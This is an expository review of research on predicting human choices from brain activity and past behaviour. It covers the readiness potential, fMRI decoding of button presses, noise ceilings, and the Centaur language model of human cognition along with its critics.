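A flexible enough model can fit any set of past choices, including patterns that arose by chance, so researchers should test it on data not used to build it. In an extreme example from Minnick and colleagues, one of their simpler models, which used the recent activity of all the recorded neurons, had a correlation of 1.000 with the data used to fit it and −0.015 with new data.

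The new data must also be properly separate from the data used to fit the model. Minnick and colleagues split each recording into consecutive blocks, fitted their models on earlier blocks and tested them on later ones. Neighbouring moments in a recording resemble each other, so a random split would have put near-copies of the fitted data into the test.

Trying many decoders and reporting only the best one causes another kind of leak. A useless decoder has about a 3 per cent chance of getting at least 60 out of 100 presses right. If researchers independently test 50 useless decoders, the chance that at least one reaches that score is about 76 per cent. They can avoid this by choosing a decoder on one set of data and scoring it on another.

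Testing a model on new choices by the same person in the same task shows whether a pattern lasts, but the pattern may be peculiar to that person. Testing on new people is more demanding and shows whether the pattern is shared. Binz and colleagues fitted the Centaur model to data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 per cent. The model still had some information about these people, because it predicted each choice from the earlier ones that the same person had made in the session.

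Models can also be tested on new tasks. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships), a game with three options where the closest training examples had two, and logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses a person's behaviour in one task to predict what they do in another, and reports separate scores for unseen people and unseen tasks. This is useful because a model could learn how people generally play a game without learning anything about a person that carries over to the next game.

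Brains differ, so a pattern that reliably precedes pressing the left button in one person may be unrelated to that choice in another. A model can therefore fail on new people even if each person's choices are regular. A strict regularity in one person's brain would be enough for local determination.

Predicting the next choice is also easier than predicting a whole series. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each choice right will get 20 in a row right only about 12 per cent of the time. When predicting the next choice, a model can also use what the person has just done, which it can't do when it generates the series itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted people's next choices well in tasks it was trained on but reproduced their behaviour poorly when it simulated the tasks. Binz and colleagues, however, reported humanlike simulations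 in their own tests.

### The noise ceiling

How good a prediction score is depends on the best score that any model could reach with the given kind of data. An estimate of that best score is called the noise ceiling. A score of 70 per cent may be poor if the ceiling is 95 per cent, but excellent if it is 72 per cent. Researchers usually estimate the ceiling by repeating the same situation and measuring how consistent the responses are.

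Suppose people answer a set of questions about gambles twice, and their two answers match 68 per cent of the time. We would expect this if each person had a favourite option for each question and chose it with probability 0.8 on each occasion, independently, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model given everyone's favourites, but no information about what differed between the two occasions, could then be right at most 80 per cent of the time, which would be the noise ceiling.

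A model with more data might beat the estimated ceiling. If someone deliberately varies their answers, for example, knowing the first answer helps to predict the second. *Centaur* reports two experiments in which the model substantially exceeded the ceiling because it could use a person's other choices in the session, which the standard estimate ignores. When the researchers made it predict each response independently, it reached only about half the ceiling. A ceiling therefore depends on the data available, and the variation that remains unexplained at the ceiling may have causes that nobody recorded.

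Differences between people can also lower a ceiling. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) tested models that made the same predictions for everyone who saw the same faces. Since people disagreed, no such model could match them all. The study estimated a range for the ceiling by comparing each person's judgements with the group average, calculated with that person included (the upper bound) and without them (the lower bound). A model that was given information about who was judging could in principle do better.

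To estimate the ceiling for brain activity, researchers commonly show someone the same stimuli many times, split the recordings into two halves, average each half and calculate the correlation r between the two averages. The estimated ceiling for predicting the average of all the recordings is then √(2r/(1 + r)). If r is 0.5, the ceiling is about 0.82. A common mistake is to leave out the square root, which would give 0.67.

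This ceiling also depends on the amount of data. If the noise in a single recording has four times the variance of the repeatable response, the best possible correlation is 0.45 for one recording but 0.89 for the average of 16. Averaging removes much of the noise but doesn't make the person's brain more predictable.

In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) analysed the usual methods mathematically and tested them on simulated recordings, for which the true ceiling is known. The estimates were often too low, mainly because the response itself may change from one repetition to the next, so the methods count some predictable differences as noise. This usually happens when the "repetitions" come from different people, but it can also happen within one person, for instance as a picture becomes familiar. The estimates can also be too high,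 because the methods count a disturbance shared by several recordings as a repeatable response.

Underestimating the ceiling makes a model look closer to the best possible score than it is. If a model scores 0.4 and the estimated ceiling is 0.5, it has reached 80 per cent of that estimate. But the true ceiling could be as high as 1, which would make the figure 40 per cent. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range, here 40 to 80 per cent.

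For many choices, there isn't even a rough estimate of the ceiling. *Centaur* points out that a ceiling is hard to estimate when each choice depends on earlier ones, as in most of its experiments. It is even harder to estimate for spontaneous button presses, because there is no stimulus to repeat. These methods therefore can't show whether the 60 per cent in the button experiment was close to the best possible score or far below it.

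## Predicting choices from brain activity

### The build-up before a movement

This research began with *Time of conscious intention to act in relation to onset of cerebral activity* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983). The researchers asked five volunteers to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. Each volunteer watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. The researchers recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp and averaged it over 40 movements at a time. The readiness potential, a gradual change in brain activity before a movement, began on average about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge, but the researchers did not use it to predict movements.

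Many people took this to mean that the brain decides before the person does. Critics replied that a third of a second is a small gap to measure with a fast clock and people's reports of their own urges. A more basic problem for prediction is that Libet's group had only recordings that ended in a movement, because the computer stored the preceding stretch only when muscle activity at the start of a movement triggered it. The group therefore could not tell whether similar build-ups often faded without any movement, which would give a forecaster false alarms.

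Libet's volunteers also had only one movement to make, so the experiment could not show which option a person would choose. In *On the relation between brain potentials and the awareness of voluntary movements*, Haggard and Eimer (1999) let people use either hand. The readiness potential began at about the same time whether people reported deciding early or late. But the difference in activity between the two sides of the brain, which depends on which hand is about to move, appeared earlier when people reported deciding earlier. Haggard and Eimer concluded that awareness of a decision is linked to preparing a specific movement. Schlegel and colleagues tried to replicate the study in 2013 and did not find the same pattern.

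### How random fluctuations could produce the build-up

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* that most of the readiness potential may not be preparation for a particular movement. People in Libet's task have no reason to move at one moment rather than another. On this account, the instruction to move at some point raises activity in the motor system fairly close to the threshold for moving, and random fluctuations then determine when it crosses.

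Let x be the level of activity. In each small time step Δt, x changes by

(I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

I is a constant push towards moving, which represents the person's knowledge that they should not wait forever. The term kx is a leak that pulls x down more strongly the higher x gets. ξ is a new random number drawn from a bell curve at each step, and c sets the size of the noise. The person moves when x reaches a threshold.

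Schurger and colleagues set c at 0.1 and chose the other values to fit how long people waited before pressing a button: I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, x would rise from zero and level off at I/k, or 0.22, so the person would never move. With noise, x wanders around 0.22 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The threshold is less than one standard deviation above the average, so x usually crosses it before long. The leak also determines how long a fluctuation lasts, roughly 1/k, or two seconds.

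Suppose someone runs this model 1,000 times, aligns the runs at the moment each crosses the threshold, and averages them at each point before it. At the crossing, every run is at 0.298. A twentieth of a second earlier, nearly all of them are close to it, because x can't move far in that time. Several seconds earlier, some runs are high and others low, so their average is near 0.22. The average therefore climbs smoothly over about two seconds, even though nothing in the model was preparing to cross at that moment. Likewise, if share prices moved at random, their average over the weeks before each share first reached £100 would climb towards £100.

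The model's average closely matched the readiness potential of 14 volunteers (r² = 0.96) up to 150 milliseconds before the press. This is better evidence than an ordinary good fit because Schurger and colleagues had chosen the model's values to match the waiting times, not the brain recordings. Nearby values fitted the potential less well.

They also predicted that, if the fluctuations go on all the time, a person who has to move at an unexpected moment should react faster when activity happens to be near the threshold already. To test this, they ran a second experiment in which clicks at random times told volunteers to press at once. The fastest third of reactions followed a stronger readiness-like signal than the slowest third. This difference was already there in the half-second before the click, when volunteers could not have been preparing for it because its timing was unpredictable.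 The researchers excluded the trials, about 4 per cent of the total, in which volunteers said "coincidence" to report that the click came just as they were about to move anyway. Fast reactions also came no later in the trial than slow ones, so a growing readiness to move does not explain the difference.

Schurger and colleagues use the word "decision" only for the crossing of the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the press. Their volunteers reported feeling the urge to move at almost the same time, 152 milliseconds before the press on average. If the model is right, the start of the readiness potential is not a decision that the person learns about later. Activity may fall back before it reaches the threshold, so predicting a movement from every rise would produce many false alarms. The researchers suggest this is why the readiness potential has worked poorly in devices that try to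 detect when a person wants to move. In a later experiment, people could often cancel a movement even after a computer had detected the build-up.

Schurger and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, not that it does. Their model also treats each trial as independent, but participants tended to wait a long time on a trial if they had done so on the previous one, and they slightly preferred to press when the dot was in the lower half of the clock. Both habits could help predict when someone will press without any brain data. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018), Schurger replaced the model's noise with noise in which each value resembles the ones before it, as in real brain recordings.

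Other evidence suggests that something more orderly happens as well. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, gave people a dull wait for a target and let them skip ahead when they liked. In a comparison block, the volunteers skipped only when told to. Before freely chosen skips, recordings from different trials became more alike than before instructed ones, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The accumulator model could reproduce this only with the added assumption that its noise shrinks before the action. So fluctuations may largely determine when a movement starts without being all that happens beforehand. (The "noise" in such a model stands for whatever it leaves out, which may or may not involve objective chance.)

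### Forecasting which option a person will choose

In their button experiment, Soon and colleagues addressed two weaknesses of Libet's. They looked for brain activity that differed between two options, and for activity so early that small errors in the reported time of the decision would not matter. Volunteers watched a screen that showed a new letter every half-second, and after each button press they picked out the letter that was showing when they decided. For 88.6 per cent of presses, they reported deciding within the second before.

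The researchers tested 36 people in advance, scanned 14 who pressed the two buttons about equally often, and analysed data from 12. They did not ask people to balance their presses, because keeping count would have encouraged planning. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that lag a few seconds behind neural activity. For each small cluster of points in the brain and each two-second interval, the researchers trained a decoder on nine five-minute runs and tested it on the tenth.

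Two regions gave information about the coming press: the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and an area around the precuneus, towards the back. They did so seven seconds before the reported decision, or up to ten seconds allowing for the lag. Overall activity in these regions did not rise beforehand or differ between left and right, and only the fine pattern of activity differed. The motor cortex gave much better information, with accuracies of up to about 75 per cent, but only after the decision, while people were carrying it out.

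Soon and colleagues also tried to predict when people would decide. Areas involved in preparing movements carried information about the timing up to five seconds ahead, while the frontopolar cortex did so only just before the decision. The effect was again small. A decoder distinguished activity six seconds before a decision from activity ten seconds before it with 56.7 per cent accuracy.

The well-known figure of about 60 per cent is the accuracy of predictions from data combined across several presses, not of forecasts of single presses. Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013) point out in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* that the decoder worked on estimates for whole runs. Each estimate combined the left presses or the right presses in a run of only about ten presses, which reduced the noise. If each estimate averaged five presses with independent noise, 60 per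 cent accuracy for the estimates would correspond to only about 55 per cent for single presses. This rough calculation suggests that using these patterns to predict each press would have worked little better than guessing.

The basic finding has held up in similar experiments, several of them from the same group. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the button task with a stronger scanner. They could distinguish left from right choices about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision, and accuracy peaked at 57 per cent just before it. The predictive region was again in the frontopolar cortex, but on the left side instead of the right, and the informative patterns were different in every participant.

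Soon, He and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting free choices for abstract intentions*, tested whether such signals exist only for movements. People freely chose whether to add or subtract two numbers before the numbers appeared. The possible answers then appeared in random positions, so the choice of arithmetic did not determine which button to press. In 17 people, activity in the medial frontopolar cortex predicted the choice with 59.5 per cent accuracy up to four seconds before the reported decision, and activity around the precuneus did so with 59.0 per cent. Activity in the motor areas did not predict the choice. The early signals therefore can't just be preparation for a hand movement. *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement* (2019) reports earlier signals, up to 11 seconds before people decided what to imagine.

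In all these studies, the researchers aligned the recordings to the moment of the decision, which they learned only afterwards. Rusconi and Valleriani showed in *Predict or classify* (2016) that this step can mislead. They simulated random decisions between two equivalent options, using signals that contained no information for predicting the choice. When they aligned the trials to their final event, standard decoders distinguished the two kinds of trial better than chance long before that event.

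Lining up trials by the time of the button press can help a decoder. Suppose a slowly wandering signal leads to a left press when it gets high enough and a right press when it gets low enough. Two seconds before a left press, the signal will usually be fairly high already, because it needs time to climb. A decoder trained only on recordings from exactly two seconds before a press can exploit this. Forecasting is harder than telling finished trials apart, because someone watching live does not know when the press will come, and the same high signal may fade and turn low before anything happens. This effect could explain predictions made several seconds before a press only if the relevant fluctuations last that long.

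### The dispute over previous choices

When people try to choose randomly between two options, they tend to switch more often than a coin would. Lages and Jaworska (2012) asked in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?* whether this habit alone could produce the accuracies reported from brain scans. They repeated the button task with 20 students and no scanner, and trained a decoder of the same type to predict each press from the one before.

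For the 12 students who met the original study's standard for balanced pressing, the previous press predicted the next with 61.6 per cent accuracy. For all 19 students whose data they could use, the figure was 55.4 per cent, which was not significantly better than guessing. Lages and Jaworska also repeated an earlier adding-and-subtracting experiment by Haynes and colleagues (2007), in which people held their choice in mind for a while before acting on it. There, the previous choice predicted the next with 64.1 per cent accuracy. (Haynes's group had reached 71 per cent from scans in one region and 61 per cent in another, after the choice but before the arithmetic.)

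Lages and Jaworska worried that a decoder might pick up traces of the last choice in a brain scan and predict the next one from the person's habit of switching. Soon and colleagues had trained their decoder on equal numbers of left and right presses, but the presses that came before those may still have been unbalanced, so a trace of the earlier press could have helped the decoder. Lages and Jaworska wrote that behaviour alone was not enough to dismiss the brain results.

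Allefeld and colleagues, a group that included Soon and Haynes, then analysed the choices of the original volunteers. The dependence on previous choices was there too. The figures for both tasks are:

| What the prediction used | Left or right | Add or subtract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scan before the reported decision | about 60% | 59.5% |
| Previous choice, original volunteers (Allefeld and colleagues) | 64% | 62% |
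| Previous choice, new volunteers (Lages and Jaworska) | 61.6% (12 selected), 55.4% (19) | 64.1% |

The scan scores are for averages over a run and the others are for single choices, so they are not directly comparable. The average scores also hide large differences between people. In the button task, the previous press predicted the next with 75 per cent accuracy for one volunteer and 36 per cent for another, whose habits presumably changed between runs.

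Allefeld and colleagues nevertheless described the choices as close to random. They measured how uncertain each choice remained given the previous two, and got 0.94 bits for the button task and about 0.965 for the arithmetic task, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. The 0.94 bits and the 64 per cent accuracy express the same result on different scales, because a predictor that is right 64 per cent of the time provides only about 0.06 bits of information per choice, which leaves 0.94.

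Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes*, repeated the criticism after the 2013 study appeared. Their example was ten choices in the order S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S, where A means adding and S subtracting. There are five of each, as there might be with a coin, but A is followed by S three times out of five, and S is followed by A three times out of four. Someone who guessed the first choice and then always predicted a switch would expect to be right 65 per cent of the time. An equal split can therefore hide a pattern, though a rule that fits ten choices after the fact might do no better than guessing on the next ten.

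In *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014) tested directly whether the early signal was only left over from the previous choice. They reran their decoders on both experiments, but labelled each pattern with the choice the person had made on the trial before. If the signal were only a leftover, the decoders should have identified the previous choice better than the upcoming one. They did not identify the previous choice significantly better than chance in any of the regions, and they did significantly worse than with the original labels.

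The predictions are also hard to explain as a simple leftover signal from the previous press. Suppose the scan revealed only the previous press, with accuracy a, and the next press differed from it 64 per cent of the time. Predictions of the next press would then be right with probability 0.64a + 0.36(1 − a). To reach 60 per cent, a would have to be about 0.86, and even a perfect reading of the previous press would give only 64 per cent. A similar calculation for averaged patterns also requires an accuracy above 80 per cent, far more than the scans achieved for either press.

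Both sides now agree that the choices depended on earlier ones, and the reanalysis makes it unlikely that the scans simply detected the last choice. But it does not show that the scans add anything to predictions based on a person's past choices. Data from a volunteer who vaguely planned to switch would pass the shifted-label test, because the activity would relate to the coming choice, not the old one. Lages and colleagues had asked for separate analyses of trials that followed each kind of choice, and for tests against each person's own habits. Relabelling does not replace those checks. The 2019 imagery study also passed the shifted-label test, yet it treats the possibility that a decoder exploits non-random choices as a separate issue.

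Soon and colleagues accept that successive choices must be connected somehow, since a choice doesn't come out of nowhere. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) describes an experiment by Bode's group in which people judged images that contained only visual noise. Their brain activity before an image appeared partly predicted their answer, and their recent answers also biased the next one. In such a case, past choices may help produce the brain state that the decoder detects, and it would then be a mistake to ask which of the two really predicts the next choice.

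### Electrodes inside the brain

Recordings from inside the skull give stronger signals than scans or electrodes on the scalp. Doctors sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and some of these patients volunteer for experiments. *Internally generated preactivation of single neurons in human medial frontal cortex predicts volition* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011) reports recordings from 1,019 neurons in 12 patients who performed a version of Libet's task. Many neurons gradually increased or decreased their firing rate over about a second and a half before the reported urge. A decoder using 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, pooled from different patients, could detect a coming decision with more than 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the time at which patients said they had made it. It could also estimate the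 time of the decision to within a few hundred milliseconds.

These predictions concern whether and when a person will decide. Some neurons also carried information about which hand the person chose. According to *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions*, when patients chose a hand, neurons on the opposite side of the brain from that hand increased their firing more than neurons on the same side.

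The 80 per cent figure comes from comparing short stretches of recording just before a decision with earlier stretches from the same trials. Schurger and colleagues note that their point about backward averaging applies here too, because every trial in the comparison ended in a movement. A random rise in activity that happened to cross the threshold would look different from the baseline. The figure therefore does not show how many false alarms there would be if the neurons were used to predict decisions in a continuous recording.

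In *Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset*, Maoz and colleagues (2012) had patients with implanted electrodes play a game against an opponent. After a five-second countdown, both players raised a hand. The patient won money if the two hands were different and lost it if they were the same, and so had a reason to be unpredictable. In two patients, a computer predicted in real time which hand they would raise, half a second before the signal to move, with 68 per cent accuracy.

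The researchers then built an improved system and tested it on stored recordings from seven patients. It predicted the correct hand in 83 per cent of trials. When the researchers excluded the 30 per cent of trials with the least certain predictions, accuracy rose to 92 per cent, so the signal was much more informative on some trials than on others. But the patients knew exactly when they had to move and did not report when they had made up their minds. Some may have chosen a hand early in the countdown, in which case the computer detected a decision they had already made consciously. This makes the result hard to compare with the weaker but earlier forecasts from fMRI.

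Brain implants have since become much better at decoding what someone is trying to do. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded brain activity from people with severe paralysis while they imagined speaking. Their system decoded imagined sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words with up to 74 per cent accuracy. This is far more information than one bit per choice, but the researchers told the participants which sentences to imagine, and the system decoded the words as they were imagined rather than forecasting a choice.

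Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) directly studied the timing of intentions in a paralysed man with an implant in his primary motor cortex. The implant detected his attempts to move and stimulated his muscles to move his hand. Activity in the recorded neurons largely coincided with when he reported intending to move, so it gave little or no advance warning. Neither study improves on the forecasts from 2011 and 2012. The best of those were a little over 80 per cent accurate less than a second ahead, while forecasts made several seconds ahead were about 60 per cent accurate.

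### Choices that matter to the person

Nearly all of these experiments deliberately used arbitrary choices, in which people had no reason to prefer one option, so it is unclear whether the same signals precede choices that people care about. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of choice directly. Volunteers saw pairs of charities and pressed a key to choose one. In some blocks of trials, the chosen charity stood to receive $1,000, while in others both charities stood to receive $500 whichever key the volunteer pressed. The screens and movements were much the same in both conditions.

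The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent or nearly absent before the consequential ones. Maoz and colleagues explained this with a model in which two processes feed a decision, one driven by the value of the options and the other by random fluctuations. The outcome depends on value when the options matter and on the fluctuations when they don't. In the second case, averaging brain activity backwards from the movement produces a build-up. This fits the account by Schurger and colleagues well, and it means that drawing conclusions about decisions on marriage or careers from button presses is risky.

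Consequential choices can still be predictable even if no readiness potential precedes them. Other brain activity might be informative. The volunteers had also rated the charities beforehand, and when the money was at stake they usually gave it to the one they had rated higher, so the ratings alone would have predicted those choices well.

Brain activity can predict some choices that involve preferences. In *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007) showed 26 people a product, then its price, then asked whether they wanted to buy it. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, rose with how much people liked the product. When prices were excessive, activity was higher in the insula and lower in part of the prefrontal cortex. Together these signals predicted purchases a few seconds ahead with about 60 per cent accuracy. They added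 some information to people's own ratings of the products, but not much. *How We Choose One over Another* reports that synchronised activity across several brain regions predicted, trial by trial and with high accuracy, how approachable people would judge faces to be, a preference judgement with nothing at stake.

In these experiments, unlike the button task, people have information that bears on their choice. Hollmann, Rieger and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Decisions in Human Social Interactions Using Real-Time fMRI and Pattern Classification*, used a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything if it is rejected. A decoder analysed brain scans during the game and predicted, with about 70 per cent accuracy, whether people would accept before they pressed a button. But most people accept an equal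 split and many reject a very unequal one, so anyone who knew the offer could also make good predictions. The scan is useful only to the extent that it improves on those predictions.

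## Predicting choices from psychology and past behaviour

Predicting a choice often does not require a brain scan. Psychologists were predicting choices from the available options and people's past choices long before anyone tried to decode decisions from brain activity. Language models trained on records of psychology experiments now make these predictions better than most models psychologists built by hand.

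### From values to probabilities

Many people prefer a certain 3 points to a lottery that pays 4 points with 80 per cent probability and otherwise nothing, even though the lottery pays 3.2 points on average. Prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between gambles, explains this partly by proposing that people give a likely outcome less weight than its probability warrants. Someone who treats 80 per cent as though it were 60 would value the lottery at 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points, which is less than the certain 3.

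A model that simply predicted the more valuable option every time would be too confident, because people who face the same pair of options twice don't always choose the same way. Most cognitive models therefore include a rule that turns the difference in value into a probability. A common one is

P(sure option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_sure − V_lottery))),

where V is the value of an option and β is a noise parameter. The higher β is, the more consistently the person picks the option they value more. Here the difference in value is 0.6:

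| β | Probability of the sure option |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 5 | 95% |

Researchers choose the β that makes the observed choices most probable. If the person took the sure option in 77 out of 100 such choices, β would be about 2. When people learn from experience, the values change. After a slot machine pays out r points, for example, many models update its value from V to V + α(r − V), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

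β covers everything about the choices that the values leave out. Someone who always took the sure option before lunch and always took the lottery afterwards would get a β of zero from a model that ignored the time of day (if half the choices came before lunch), even though their choices followed a strict rule.

### Predicting choices without a theory

Centaur is a language model and does not use values or a noise parameter. Binz and colleagues built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which, like other language models, takes a text and gives a probability to each way it could continue. They wrote out 160 experiments in plain English, with one transcript for each person's session. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. To predict a choice, the researchers gave Centaur the transcript up to the words "You press" and took its probabilities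 for the next key.

The transcripts covered 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices, in tasks such as slot-machine games, gambles, memory tests and learning to sort objects into categories. The researchers left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They scored the model only on the keys that people pressed, so that it would learn to predict people's responses and not the wording of the instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

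For people who were not in the training data, Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice they actually made (an average loss of 0.44 per choice). Llama without the extra training assigned 56 per cent (a loss of 0.58), and the cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks assigned 57 per cent (a loss of 0.56). Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

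The advantage of seven percentage points accumulates over many choices. If the average difference of 0.13 held throughout a session of 100 choices, Centaur would assign the whole series a probability about 440,000 times higher than a cognitive model would. Llama also came strikingly close to the specialised models, even though it had not been trained to predict experimental participants.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Binz and colleagues fitted each one with a single set of parameters for everybody, because the aim was to predict the choices of people whose data had not been used for fitting. In a series of gambles, such a model has to make the same predictions for a cautious person as for a bold one. Centaur's input included the earlier part of each person's session, so its predictions for the two could differ after a few choices.

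Centaur also did better on tasks that it had not been trained on. The table gives the typical probabilities for the three main tests.

| New task | Cognitive model | Llama | Centaur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar game with a new story | 54% | 53% | 60% |
| Slot-machine game with three options | 38% | 54% | 66% |
| Logical reasoning | none available | 15% | 19% |

The cognitive model was hardly better than guessing in the three-option game, where guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. Its parameters came from a similar two-option game and did not transfer well. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur and Llama on six other kinds of task, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur predicted people's choices significantly better than Llama did in five of them.

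They also ran Centaur by feeding its choices back to it as if a person had made them. In one slot-machine game, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another game, some people plan ahead while others repeat whatever paid off last time, and Centaur's simulated players included both kinds and mixtures of the two. These results are more encouraging than the simulations in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, but the two sets of simulations tested partly different things, and reproducing a few summary statistics is easier than reproducing behaviour in general.

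### How much comes from the sequence of earlier choices

The brain-scan experiments had raised the question of whether a decoder was relying on people's habit of switching buttons. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, raised a similar question about Centaur. They separated the task description from the record of the person's choices. Centaur still predicted better than the specialised cognitive models without any task description, but in other tasks it did worse than them without the earlier choices. Xie and Zhu concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from the order of people's choices, and that it may have learned a shortcut that doesn't depend on what the task is about.

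The noise-ceiling tests by Binz and colleagues support the same conclusion. When Centaur had to predict each response independently, it did only about as well as the cognitive models.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text of the four tasks in which Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the keys pressed, or replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time. With only the keys left, Centaur still predicted significantly better than the cognitive models in two of the four tasks. With the instructions deleted or replaced, it beat them in all four. It did best with the original text, however, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

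Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The test with the letter J is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The transcripts still described what each person saw and which key they pressed, and these people were clearly not pressing J every time. A sensible human forecaster reading them would also ignore the instruction to press J. Centaur's failure to obey it shows that Centaur follows instructions poorly, but does not show that it is bad at predicting people.

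The most thorough test so far covers 27 experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained their own, smaller models on the same transcripts, then removed information in stages. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

retention = (ln k − loss with reduced text) / (ln k − loss with full text),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from guessing. A retention of 1 means that the model lost nothing, and 0 means that it did no better than guessing. The averages for eight models were:

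| What the model could read | Retention |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Same sentences, with details of what people saw and won replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only the earlier choices and a list of the possible answers | −0.26 |

For a two-option task with a full-text loss of 0.43, these figures would correspond to losses of about 0.47 without instructions, 0.72 without the details and 0.76 with only the choices, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Oh and Gobet therefore reject the idea that the order of choices is enough. They think Xie and Zhu's result holds for the two tasks that Xie and Zhu found it in, where choices depend strongly on each other, but not in general.

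This shows what information the models use, but not how much the earlier choices contain. A model with no useful information could guess and get a retention of zero. These models fell below zero because they assigned high probabilities to wrong choices, presumably since the stripped text was so unlike their training data. A model trained only on sequences of choices might do much better than guessing.

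Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the earlier trials. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, the order should not matter, and shuffling hardly changed the predictions. Shuffling changed the predictions more in a task about delayed payments, where each offer depended on the person's previous answer. This difference is hard to explain if the models had only learned a crude rule about repeating and switching.

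Centaur's predictions are just as successful even if Xie and Zhu are right about it. A tendency to switch choices or repeat the last one is a regularity in human behaviour like any other. Whether they are right matters more to psychologists who want to know why people chose as they did.

### Prediction without explanation

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and this drew most of the criticism. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Binz's group had not put the model through severe tests, meaning experiments designed to separate one psychological theory from another, and that predicting behaviour well doesn't explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and describes Centaur as a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition. On this view, the method would work on almost any data with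 some statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people, so its success is no evidence about how people think.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, take a more moderate position. A model can give the same answers as people through a different process, and it can fit the data well on average while failing on the comparison an experiment was designed to make. But they think success across many related tasks makes it less likely that the match is a coincidence, and they mention Centaur as an example.

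The critics' most memorable evidence is that Centaur can behave in ways no person could. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues tested it after its release and found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from ours. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025) reports that it could recall far more digits than a person can and produced superhuman reaction times. Bowers and colleagues say that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions can make it behave in wildly implausible ways.

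This is a failure of prediction as well as explanation. Someone with even a crude theory of memory, on which people can hold only a few items at once, could predict that nobody can repeat 50 digits after one hearing, without having seen anyone try. Centaur has no built-in limit of this kind. It could only have learned one from the transcripts or from the general knowledge it inherited from Llama, and neither ensures that it will fail where people do.

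The original study partly answers the criticism that Centaur explains nothing. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find what was missing from a simpler model that people can understand. In the experiment they chose, people saw four experts' ratings of two products and picked the better product. The experts' accuracy ranged from 60 to 90 per cent. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people first count the positive ratings and follow the best expert only if there is a tie.

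Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In one, the best and worst experts liked product A, while everyone except the best expert liked product B. The rule predicts B, by three ratings to two, but the person chose A. The other cases were similar. Because people sometimes followed a better expert against the majority, the researchers replaced the two-step rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting ratings and following the best expert. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the original rule had scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The new rule scored 71.7, so a short formula predicted the choices as well as Centaur, a model that nobody fully understands.

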